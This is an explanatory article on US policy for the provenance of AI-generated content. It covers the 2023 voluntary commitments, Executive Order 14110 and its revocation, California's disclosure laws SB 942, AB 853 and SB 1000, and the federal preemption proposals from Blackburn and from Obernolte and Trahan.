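# US policy on AI content provenance: voluntary commitments, the revoked executive order and California's disclosure law

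## The federal path from the 2023 commitments to the revoked executive order

Content provenance is where a piece of digital content came from and how people or software have changed it since. Provenance data is information about that history. US policy on the provenance of AI-generated content began in earnest in 2023, when the leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to show when a picture, video or recording came from their systems. A few months later, in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Joe Biden directed federal agencies to study the subject and write guidance on it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California had passed a disclosure law, the California AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026. The state rewrote it a month later.

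The federal government never had a rule requiring labels on AI content. It collected voluntary commitments from companies and wrote guidance, and the only binding rules came from states. People still disagree about whether the lack of a federal rule was a mistake. Some want the law to require disclosure, while others want companies to act voluntarily under a single federal standard. Companies would use the same few techniques under either approach.

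### Marking an image, and spotting an unmarked one

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, divides the life of an AI-generated image into creation, publication and consumption. For example, someone might use an image generator to make a photograph of a flooded subway station, then post it on a social network, where other people copy it. What happens to a provenance mark at each stage depends on where the mark is placed.

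Metadata is descriptive data attached to a file, like the date and camera model that a phone stores with each photo. With signed metadata, the generator writes a short statement into the file saying that it made this image at this time. It also computes a hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image, and signs the statement and hash together with a secret cryptographic key. Other people's software can then use a matching public key to confirm who signed the statement and that the image is still the one it describes. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. The main industry standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see it as Content Credentials. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so the image of the flooded station can carry a full record of its retouching.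 The record can be lost without anyone forging anything. A social network that re-encodes an upload may discard the metadata, and a screenshot is a new file that never had any. A missing record therefore proves little, since many genuine photographs have no signed record either.

A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be visible, like the name a stock-photo agency prints across its previews, or invisible, in which case the generator slightly changes many pixels to form a pattern that a matching detector can find but the eye can't. Because the pattern is in the pixels, a screenshot of the image still has it, and a robust watermark also survives some cropping, resizing and compression. Watermarks usually carry less detail than signed metadata. Some can hold a good deal of data, but NIST points out that a watermark may encode nothing beyond its own presence. An invisible watermark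 is also useless without the right detector, and one company's detector will generally find nothing in a rival's picture. A generator can use both methods, embedding an invisible watermark that is likely to survive sharing across platforms and attaching signed metadata for anyone who receives the file intact.

After-the-fact detection does not require an image's maker to do anything. Someone who comes across the flooded station on the social network runs the image through a classifier, a program trained on many real and synthetic images to recognize the traces that generation leaves behind. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, a law firm's summary of the NIST survey, gives irregular pixels as an example of such a trace. The classifier works as well on a copy as on the original if the traces survive. It has no statement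 of origin to read, so it can only estimate whether an image is synthetic, and it can mistake a real photograph for a fake or the reverse. Its advantage is that, to the extent it works, it works on images from people who had no intention of marking them, including most of those who set out to deceive.

### The companies' promise

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI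 Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

Under the fifth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to develop and deploy "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and visual content. They also agreed to build tools to determine whether their own system had made a particular item. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The companies pledged to work with each other and with standards bodies, as appropriate, on a common technical framework.

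The 2023 commitments on content provenance covered audio and visual content, but not text. Some press coverage, including DW's *AI*, listed text among the content the companies would watermark, but the White House official whom DW quoted mentioned only audio and visual content. The companies also excluded content that people can readily distinguish from reality and content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice.

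The more important limits concern which systems the promise covered. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images. An image generator already on sale in July 2023 was therefore exempt, however convincing its fakes. Even among newer systems, the promise to mark content covered only those a company introduced after developing its watermarking system, and the commitments set no deadline for developing one. Read literally, they allowed a company to work on its watermark for a long time without breaking its promise.

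The commitments also carried no penalty for companies that broke them. An Associated Press story published by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments left open who would hold the companies accountable. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, welcomed the agreement but said that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges, DW reported.

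The companies intended the promise to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House wrote in the same document that managing AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement." Neither specified whose regulations would count. A company could therefore argue that California's law has relieved it of the fifth commitment, though a critic could answer that a state law does not replace a promise made to the whole country.

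### Section 4.5, step by step

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5 dealt with provenance as part of synthetic content, which the order defined as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly modified. This definition included text as well as images, video and audio, so the order covered a wider range of content than the companies' promise. The order also aimed to establish the authenticity of the government's own digital content, whether or not AI helped make it.

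The section set out four tasks in sequence. First, the Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to send the White House a report on existing and possible future standards and tools. The report had to cover authenticating content and tracking its provenance, labelling synthetic content (with watermarks, for instance), detecting it, and preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also had to cover testing the software used for these purposes, and "auditing and maintaining" synthetic content.

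Second, within 180 days of submitting the report, Commerce had to develop guidance on tools and practices for authentication and detection, in coordination with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. Third, within 180 days of that guidance, OMB had to instruct agencies on labelling and authenticating content they produce or publish. Biden said this was meant to strengthen public confidence in official digital content. Last, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, had to "consider amending" those rules in light of the guidance, with no deadline.

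The first deadline ran from the signing of the order, and each later one ran from the completion of the previous step. The dates below are therefore the latest possible if Commerce delivered its report on time.

| Task | Who | Latest date | Position on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on standards and techniques | Commerce | 26 June 2024 | Finished by 26 July 2024; exact date not public |
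| Guidance on authentication and detection | Commerce, with OMB | 23 December 2024 | Finished only if NIST's November 2024 survey counts |
| Instructions on labelling agencies' own content | OMB | 21 June 2025 | Still to come |
| Review of procurement rules | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | None | Still to come |

In the first two rows, the day NIST submitted its report on synthetic content matters because the deadline for the guidance ran from that day. On 26 July 2024 the White House announced that NIST had submitted the report and that agencies had met every deadline in the order so far, but it did not give the day of submission. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* noted that some details of the finished work were not immediately public. Submission on 26 June would have made the guidance due on 23 December, while submission on 26 July would have made it due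 on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

Whether the guidance ever appeared depends on how one classifies the NIST survey (NIST AI 100-4), published in final form on 20 November 2024. *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, treated it as the report that fulfilled the first task. But when the Department of Commerce released the draft in April 2024, it called the survey complementary to a separate report for the White House. NIST's page on the assignment, *Synthetic Content* (2023), also described the draft as contributing to a report by the Secretary. The agencies' version fits the dates better, since the White House had announced the report's submission four months before the final survey came out.

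That leaves the survey as the only plausible candidate for the guidance, since Commerce seems to have published nothing else that would fit. Baker McKenzie called it a "guidance report", with voluntary compliance, and it covers the purposes that the guidance had to cover. But Commerce tied the draft only to the report, never to the guidance. If the survey does not count, at least one deadline was missed, whatever the White House announced. Either the report was on time and the guidance was overdue by 20 January, or the report was late and the guidance was therefore not yet due.

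The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a review of the order's first year, describes agencies as still working on authenticating government communications. Even if OMB's deadline is counted from the November survey, it did not fall until 19 May 2025.

Section 4.5 assigned all four tasks to government agencies and required no one outside government to label, watermark or disclose anything. Section 4.2, by contrast, required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training plans and safety tests. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, but he invoked no such power in section 4.5. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes even the order as a whole as applying primarily to government.

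The closest thing to a federal marking requirement came from a different part of the order and worked through government purchasing. In OMB memo M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Young (2024) told agencies to include a marking clause in contracts for general-purpose generative AI that several parts of an agency would share. The clause required the vendor to ensure that realistic audio, images and video carried a watermark, signed metadata or another technical mark that showed they were AI-generated and identified the model. Young wrote that the memo governed only agencies' own procurement and created no obligations for contractors or the public, so a vendor took on the duty only by signing a contract. The memo's terms applied to most contracts from 23 March 2025 (see also Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement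 by Federal Agencies*, 2024), after the order had been revoked.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which listed it among 78 items. The reasons he gave for the whole list concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation. The new order mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of Executive Order 14110. The revocation ended the requirements in section 4.5 that OMB write labelling instructions and that the procurement council consider them.

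Trump gave a reason specific to AI on 23 January, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He described the policies he was revoking as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in the field. He did not mention watermarks, labels or provenance, so neither order shows whether he objected to section 4.5 in particular or revoked it only as part of the Biden order. He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under that order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. OMB had 60 days to revise the purchasing memo, until 24 March 2025, one day after the marking clause began to apply to most contracts. OMB rescinded the memo in April, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, which added that directives of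 this kind would need changes to the procurement rules before they could bind contractors. Section 4.5 had asked the procurement council to consider such changes.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation nullified the order but left in place what agencies had already done under it, which is why Trump needed the review. The companies' voluntary 2023 commitments also stood, because they predated the order and had never depended on it. In 2026 NIST still offered its survey for download, with the revoked order's definition of synthetic content on the first page, and still hosted the public comments on the 2024 draft.

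## The case for mandatory disclosure, and California's law

Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's disclosure law, treats the lack of a federal marking rule as a reason for states to act. In his office's press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), he said that "in the absence of federal leadership," California was showing that innovation and consumer protection could advance together. State and federal policy diverged further that September. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding which of the legislature's new AI bills to sign, executives of top AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the legislative session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

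### Why supporters want a legal duty

Only sixteen companies signed the voluntary White House commitments. Anyone else could release an image generator without promising to mark its output, and some people don't need to build one because they can download an open model and modify it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, therefore welcomed a proposal to make every developer responsible for marking. CITED wrote of the "foundational importance of attaching content provenance to all AI-generated content" in a letter quoted in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that year's revision of the law.

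A social network also can't use a mark that its software can't read. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Becker warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" where developers adopt new kinds of marks, platforms don't read them and users never learn what they contain. Companies could agree on a common format without a law, but a law can also require developers to mark their images and platforms to read the marks. Without such a requirement, a developer gains little from marking its images if platforms discard the marks, and a platform gains little from reading marks that few images carry.

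The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that backed the law and its revision, accepts that the technology is still in development but argues that people need clear information about the probable origin of what they see. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha said California was proving it could "foster groundbreaking technological innovation while fiercely protecting the public from deception."

The Assembly committee listed serious harms, but marks would help with some much more than others. Scammers took $25.6 million from a multinational company in Hong Kong by impersonating its chief financial officer and other staff on a live video call, where an employee has no file to check. In February 2024 fake nude images of 16 eighth-graders circulated at a California middle school, and marking the images as fake would not have undone the humiliation. The case for disclosure is strongest when a recording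 spreads through large platforms and people's reaction depends on whether it's real, as with the fake audio of a candidate that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election. Becker's office conceded that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation or fraud.

The Assembly committee described California's approach as a plan to label AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. The legislature began with the labels for AI content.

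### SB 942: the makers of AI systems

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) on 19 September 2024. It placed duties on a "covered provider", meaning anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

The main duty was to put a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that people don't readily perceive, in every image, video or audio clip the system created. As far as was technically feasible and reasonable, the mark had to convey:

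- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The mark could contain these four details or link to a permanent web page that did. It had to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards and, to the extent technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove." The bill did not specify a technique. Signed metadata can easily hold all four details. Because the bill allowed a link, an invisible watermark could hold just enough data to lead a reader to that page.

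A covered provider also had to offer a manifest disclosure, a label that a person can easily see or hear. The user could decline it, so California never required visible labels on AI content. The bill's definition of generative AI includes systems that write, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out that the disclosure duties leave out text.

Each provider had to run a free public "AI detection tool" that could read the marks. A user could upload a file or paste a link, and the tool had to help them assess whether that provider's system had made or altered the content. It had to show any data it found about the system, without revealing personal information. No tool had to detect content from other providers' systems, so someone who came across the picture of the flooded subway station might have to try one company's tool after another.

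Under the bill, an AI maker that licensed its system to other businesses also had to require them by contract to keep the latent disclosure working. If the maker learned that a licensee had disabled the disclosure, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence.

A provider that broke the law owed $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation. The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue for the penalty and recover legal fees if they won, but private citizens could not sue.

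### AB 853: platforms, model hosts and cameras

The law was due to start on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, postponed the start to 2 August 2026 and extended the law to companies that distribute content or make recording devices. Becker's press release gives the new date as 1 August, but the date in the statute is 2 August.

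| Who | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show users what it says about an item's origin, let them inspect it, and avoid knowingly stripping it | 1 January 2027 |
| Websites that host AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
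| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a latent disclosure by default in recordings from new devices, with a choice for the user | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale in California from that date |

The platform duties are meant to stop social networks from discarding metadata, and the camera duty is meant to give more genuine photographs a provenance record. Both depend on a common format. Under AB 853, platforms had to look only for provenance data that followed "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body." The bill doesn't name C2PA, the obvious candidate. A watermark that only the company's own detector can read would not qualify.

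In 2026 the legislature rewrote the platforms' duties before they took effect. AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) extends the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from a platform. It also covers data associated with a file but not stored inside it. If a platform lets people download the provenance data separately, the format must make it hard to attach the data to unrelated content. Otherwise, someone could attach a real photograph's record to a fake. The bill also explicitly exempts platforms from duties involving marks that don't work with widely adopted specifications.

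Newsom's office, in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), summarised one of the new laws as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark." If this refers to AB 2713, the summary is too broad. The bill forbids large platforms from knowingly removing standard provenance data, but it does not stop an ordinary user from taking a screenshot.

### SB 1000: the September 2026 rewrite

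Becker meant SB 1000 to correct the law before it took effect, but the legislature did not finish with the bill until late August. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it took effect at once as an urgency measure, so the original version applied for about eight weeks. The Assembly passed the bill 72–0, and the official analysis listed no opponents, according to CalMatters's (2026) record of the bill.

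One of Becker's reasons was that SB 942 did not require marks to work with widely adopted standards. This slightly misdescribes his earlier bill, which required consistency with "widely accepted industry standards." But the rules for developers and platforms still did not match, because AB 853 required platforms to read only specifications from a standards-setting body, and a developer could have followed an industry practice that no such body had adopted. Under SB 1000, the latent disclosure must be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards," which is closer to the platforms' rule but not identical.

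The largest change was to drop the million-user threshold. Anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California is now a covered provider. The Senate committee said this would include people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker argued that adding provenance data costs little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains a large model from scratch, but less so for a hobbyist who has spent a few hundred dollars adapting an existing one, and the change was meant to cover hobbyists too.

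SB 1000 also requires marks on content that an AI system has altered, whereas SB 942 required the latent disclosure only for content the system created. If someone uses AI to add floodwater to a real photograph of a subway station, the result now needs a mark that states whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing and colour correction don't count. The bill also renames the AI detection tool a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool reads marks and doesn't have to estimate anything about unmarked files. A provider may now send users to a suitable third-party tool instead of running its own.

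The rules for licensees changed as well. A provider must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the licence. It does not have to look for violations, but if it later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives the notice must fix the system or stop using it, and report which it has done within 96 hours. If the licensee does not report, or reports having done neither, the provider must inform the attorney general.

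Suppose an image generator has 50,000 monthly users, is open to the public in California and adds no latent disclosure. Before 30 September 2026, its maker was not a covered provider and had no duties under the statute, though if it had licensed the system from a larger company, its contract should have required it to keep the marks. Since that day, it has had the same duties as the largest AI companies, with no grace period. The penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days of non-compliance would cost $150,000, plus the government's legal fees if the government won.

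That is $3 for each monthly user. The figure assumes one violation a day, however many images the generator produces. If the maker had also failed to provide a verification tool, a prosecutor might try to count two violations a day and ask for $300,000. The text doesn't expressly rule this out, but it refers to each day that a provider is "in violation of this chapter", which suggests one penalty a day.

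On the same reading, a company with a hundred million users would also owe $150,000 for the month, and about $1.8 million for a full year. That penalty could put a small developer out of business but would have little effect on a large one. The daily count applies to covered providers, large platforms and device makers, but not to websites that host models, which are liable for $5,000 per violation with no rule on how to count violations over time.

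### The argument over visible labels

SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer a manifest disclosure. CITED objected, calling such labels "the most accessible way a consumer can quickly discern the origins of digital content" and arguing that in the vast majority of cases their usefulness outweighed the risk of misleading people. A latent disclosure helps people only if they or their platform check for it.

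Becker replied that visible labels send "a binary signal". People take labelled content to be suspect and unlabelled content to be authentic, whether or not they are right. The Senate committee also reported a concern that labels would be easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, wrote that offenders on the dark web reportedly label real images of child sexual abuse as "AI-generated" in the hope that investigators will turn to other cases.

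ForensicVB's example is a good reason for investigators to distrust labels but a weak reason to repeal this duty, because an offender can write "AI-generated" on a real photograph whatever options a generator offers. The repeal also removed little of the public's protection against deception, since the label was optional and anyone out to deceive would have declined it. It mainly affects honest users, who can no longer count on a durable label being available.

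Becker's point about unlabelled content is stronger, but it also applies to the system he prefers. From January 2027 large platforms must tell users when provenance data identifies an item as AI-generated, and many users will probably assume that items without such a notice are real. A notice based on signed data is at least harder to fake than a caption, and once cameras embed provenance records, some real photographs will have a notice of their own. But CITED's objection holds for pictures received by email or found on small websites, where viewers see no provenance information unless they run the file through a verification tool.

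SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the revised law permits. If a city attorney had sued a provider in August for failing to offer visible labels, the provider would have avoided the penalty.

### What industry and disability advocates asked for

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, took a "support if amended" position and praised the bill for choosing latent disclosures over manifest labelling, which it called unfeasible. It asked for an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, because a provider can't control what its customers' users generate. It also wanted more freedom to use operational data to maintain and improve the verification tool, and it wanted licensees to be responsible for their own compliance, without developers having to police them. The final text has no business exemption and limits personal data to what is "strictly necessary"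 for compliance. The August amendments came closer to TechNet's request on licensees by introducing the notice procedure and requiring licensees to fix the problem themselves.

Disability Rights California worried about people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy, who may use an AI voice in place of natural speech. A mark on the recording could make their own words appear synthetic and "inadvertently disclose a person's disability status." The group suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology. Becker feared that bad actors would exploit an outright exemption, and at first proposed only that the latent disclosure state whether the system was primarily assistive.

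The final law exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that falsely claiming the exemption carries a $50,000 penalty, ten times the ordinary amount. The statute applies the penalty per violation and counts each day separately. From 2029 the mark must state whether the system is primarily assistive. This disclosure answers the complaint that a mark makes a disabled person's speech look fake, but it worsens the privacy problem, because anyone who inspects the file may be able to infer that the speaker has a disability.

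### Which entertainment is exempt

Accounts of the entertainment exemption differ because the Assembly amended SB 1000 late. SB 942 exempted any product that provided "exclusively non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences." An early version of SB 1000 would have exempted only video game systems incapable of highly realistic output. Becker had dropped that change by June, so the Assembly committee reported that the scope would stay the same. On 21 August the Assembly amended the bill again, and the enacted text exempts only products that provide "exclusively non-user-generated videogames." Television, streaming, movies and other interactive experiences have therefore lost their exemption, as Morrison Foerster correctly describes.

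The change will probably make little difference to a conventional film studio. The duty to mark falls on whoever makes a publicly accessible AI system, so a studio that shows a film made with another company's generator does not become a covered provider. The change matters more to a streaming service that uses its own public AI system to generate scenes as people watch, because it could have claimed the old exemption but can't claim the new one.

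### Washington State, New York and Europe

Washington State's legislature has adopted a similar law, HB 1170. According to CITED's letter in the Senate committee's analysis, the bill mirrored California's act, including the manifest disclosure option that California has since repealed. Unless Washington repeals that option too, a company may have to offer visible labels there but not in California. New York has a narrower law on synthetic performers in advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) compares it with SB 1050, a separate California law that requires advertisers to disclose the prominent use of AI-generated performers. These laws require advertisers to tell the audience, but don't require generators to mark their files.

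The closest parallel abroad is the European Union's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, who chaired the working group on marking and detection, said in Becker's press release that the California law had been instrumental in helping them define and negotiate the European rules. They said the two sets of rules were aligned and that the European rules would also start on 2 August 2026. A developer that sells in both markets may therefore be able to use much the same marking system, which would lower the cost of complying with California's law.

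## The case for voluntary action and a single federal standard

A developer that can use one marking system for California and Europe may still face different rules in Washington State, and more as other legislatures act. Trump made the same complaint about AI regulation in general in November 2025, when he declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." Jung (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, quotes the remark in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, in a history of the campaign to have federal law displace state law (preemption).

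Critics of the patchwork of state laws disagree about what should replace it. Some want government scientists to write voluntary standards and no legislature to require marks. Others want Congress to impose its own duties, and one of the clearest proposals for a federal marking mandate comes from a member of Congress who opposes preemption altogether.

### The complaint about state mandates

A public image generator usually has users in every state. If each state defined AI-altered content differently and required different details in a mark, the developer would have to check its system against every state's rules. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, proponents of a single federal baseline argue that nationally consistent standards better support innovation.

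Small developers have the most to fear from disclosure laws because they have few lawyers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to a draft federal bill, makes this objection to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so "open-source developers, startups and frontier labs alike have to comply." The same objection applies to the state's provenance law, because SB 1000 removed its million-user threshold.

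For provenance, though, fifty different state regimes are still a prediction. California and Washington State have adopted laws on how AI generators mark their output, and New York's law concerns advertisers. A developer could meet the main requirements of both western states by putting a latent mark in all its output and offering a visible label everywhere. This approach would fail only if states required incompatible formats. The legal paperwork is harder to standardise, and California alone has already changed its deadlines for dealing with licensees.

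Critics also argue that early mandates fix immature techniques in law. California offers some evidence for this, since the legislature postponed its law once before it took effect and repealed the visible-label option soon after, so a company that had built the label on time had built something the law no longer required. But both versions of the law refer to industry standards rather than naming a technique, and engineers can revise those standards without new legislation. A legal duty to follow widely recognised standards still favours whichever standard is already widely recognised, because a developer with a better mark would have to support the old one as well.

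### Federal policy after the revocation

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained the administration's first detailed statement on synthetic media after it revoked Biden's order. The plan treated deepfakes largely as a problem of evidence. It recommended that NIST consider turning a programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark, and that the Justice Department help agencies decide when to admit suspect recordings in their hearings. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed that May to combat non-consensual intimate images. These measures can help judges assess suspect files, but they don't call for makers of image generators to mark their output.

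Congress had just refused to clear the field of state laws. Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, and the Senate voted it down 99–1. Trump then turned to the executive branch. In an order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones" and gave several agencies work to do:

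- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of "onerous" state laws, and to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when its authority over deception preempts state AI laws.
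- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of Commerce's evaluation.

California's provenance law was a plausible candidate for the Commerce list because Trump told the department to include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also ordered a proposal for federal legislation that would not override state laws on subjects such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI. He did not name provenance as one of those subjects.

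Accounts conflict on whether the Commerce Department ever published its list. Jung, writing on 22 June 2026, found that it had published neither the evaluation nor the funding notice, more than three months after the deadline. Jung's account is better evidence than a summary that treats the order's deadline as the publication date. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90-day period could not begin. The FTC was late too, although it had said in April that its statement would come out "very soon". Only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up the task force on 9 January.

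The task force's first success came in a case unrelated to provenance. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April over the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Because the state yielded so quickly, the case is a poor guide to how a contested one would go. Jung also points out that the department relied on a private company to sue and would find it harder to bring a case alone.

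Trump's December order cites Colorado's law as its example of a bad state law and doesn't name California's provenance law, SB 942. The first federal document to single it out seems to be the guide from Trahan's office, which describes a proposal in Congress and has no legal force.

In March 2026 the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens." California's disclosure law may not impose an undue burden, since many companies can satisfy it with marks they already add.

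### Blackburn's draft: a choice for users, a duty for platforms

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wants Congress to replace the patchwork of state laws with enforceable federal rules. She outlined her bill in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contrasting "federal standards and protections" with "AI amnesty", her term for blocking state laws without putting protections in their place. One supporter, the Alliance for a Better Future, said in her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that "a national standard worth passing must balance protection with national interest."

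Sen. Marsha Blackburn released the text of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* summarises Title XIV as federal transparency guidelines for "marking, authenticating and detecting AI-generated content." NIST would bring companies and government together to develop voluntary standards for provenance data, watermarks and detection. It would also run a public education campaign and research ways to prevent tampering with provenance data and watermarks.

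The full draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, would require anyone who commercially offers a tool whose primary purpose is to create synthetic content to let users attach provenance data showing that the content is synthetic. If a user attaches the data, the toolmaker would have to take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove. These duties would begin two years after enactment. Users could still choose to leave their files unmarked, whereas California requires a latent mark regardless of the user's choice.

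Under Blackburn's draft, someone who generates a fake picture of a flooded subway station to start a panic could leave the provenance option off. The draft would do more for a news photographer who wants credit for a real picture, because it requires commercial editing tools to offer the same option for human work. It also bars companies from training AI on work that carries provenance data unless the owner consents. The data would therefore also serve as a "do not train" notice, which may matter more to artists than the label does to viewers.

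Blackburn's proposal would restrict large platforms more than users. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would forbid them to strip provenance data or separate it from the content so that users can't reach it, except for security research. A platform would count as large if it had $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly users in at least three of the previous twelve months. Unlike California's ban, the proposal's ban on platforms isn't limited to knowing removal, so a platform whose software automatically discards metadata would find it harder to argue that it didn't know. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the rules, and owners of marked work could sue over removal of the provenance data, which private citizens can't do under California's law.

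The bill might not displace California's law. Jung reads it as preempting state laws that conflict with it, but the provenance title has no preemption clause, and a clause near the end of the bill preserves "generally applicable" law. That clause probably doesn't protect California's act, which applies specifically to AI, but the act could survive without it. A company could obey both sets of rules by marking everything and also offering the federal option. To defeat California's mandate, the company would have to persuade a court that Congress meant the user's choice to be final.

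Blackburn's office presents the bill as codifying Trump's executive order. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, judged in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the bill ran counter to the order. IAPP's view is more persuasive on provenance, because new duties backed by private lawsuits are hard to reconcile with a "minimally burdensome" standard.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft: voluntary standards in place of SB 942

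Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy can last only "if it's written by both parties."

The bipartisan AI draft imposes mandates on safety but relies on voluntary standards for provenance. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes compulsory safety plans and outside audits for the largest developers, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to the summary, the draft would preempt California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942, and NIST would develop voluntary standards "in lieu of government-mandated content provenance requirements." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that the draft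 would preempt the watermarking portion of SB 942. The preemption would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

The draft's text fits this explanation less well. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* says section 121 bars state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their deployment, distribution, offering or use. California could argue that its duty arises when a company offers a system to the public and concerns what the system produces. A developer would reply that building a watermark into a model is part of developing it, and would cite Trahan's guide. The answer might depend on the technique, because some watermarking methods change the model itself, while ordinary software can attach signed metadata after the model has finished the image.

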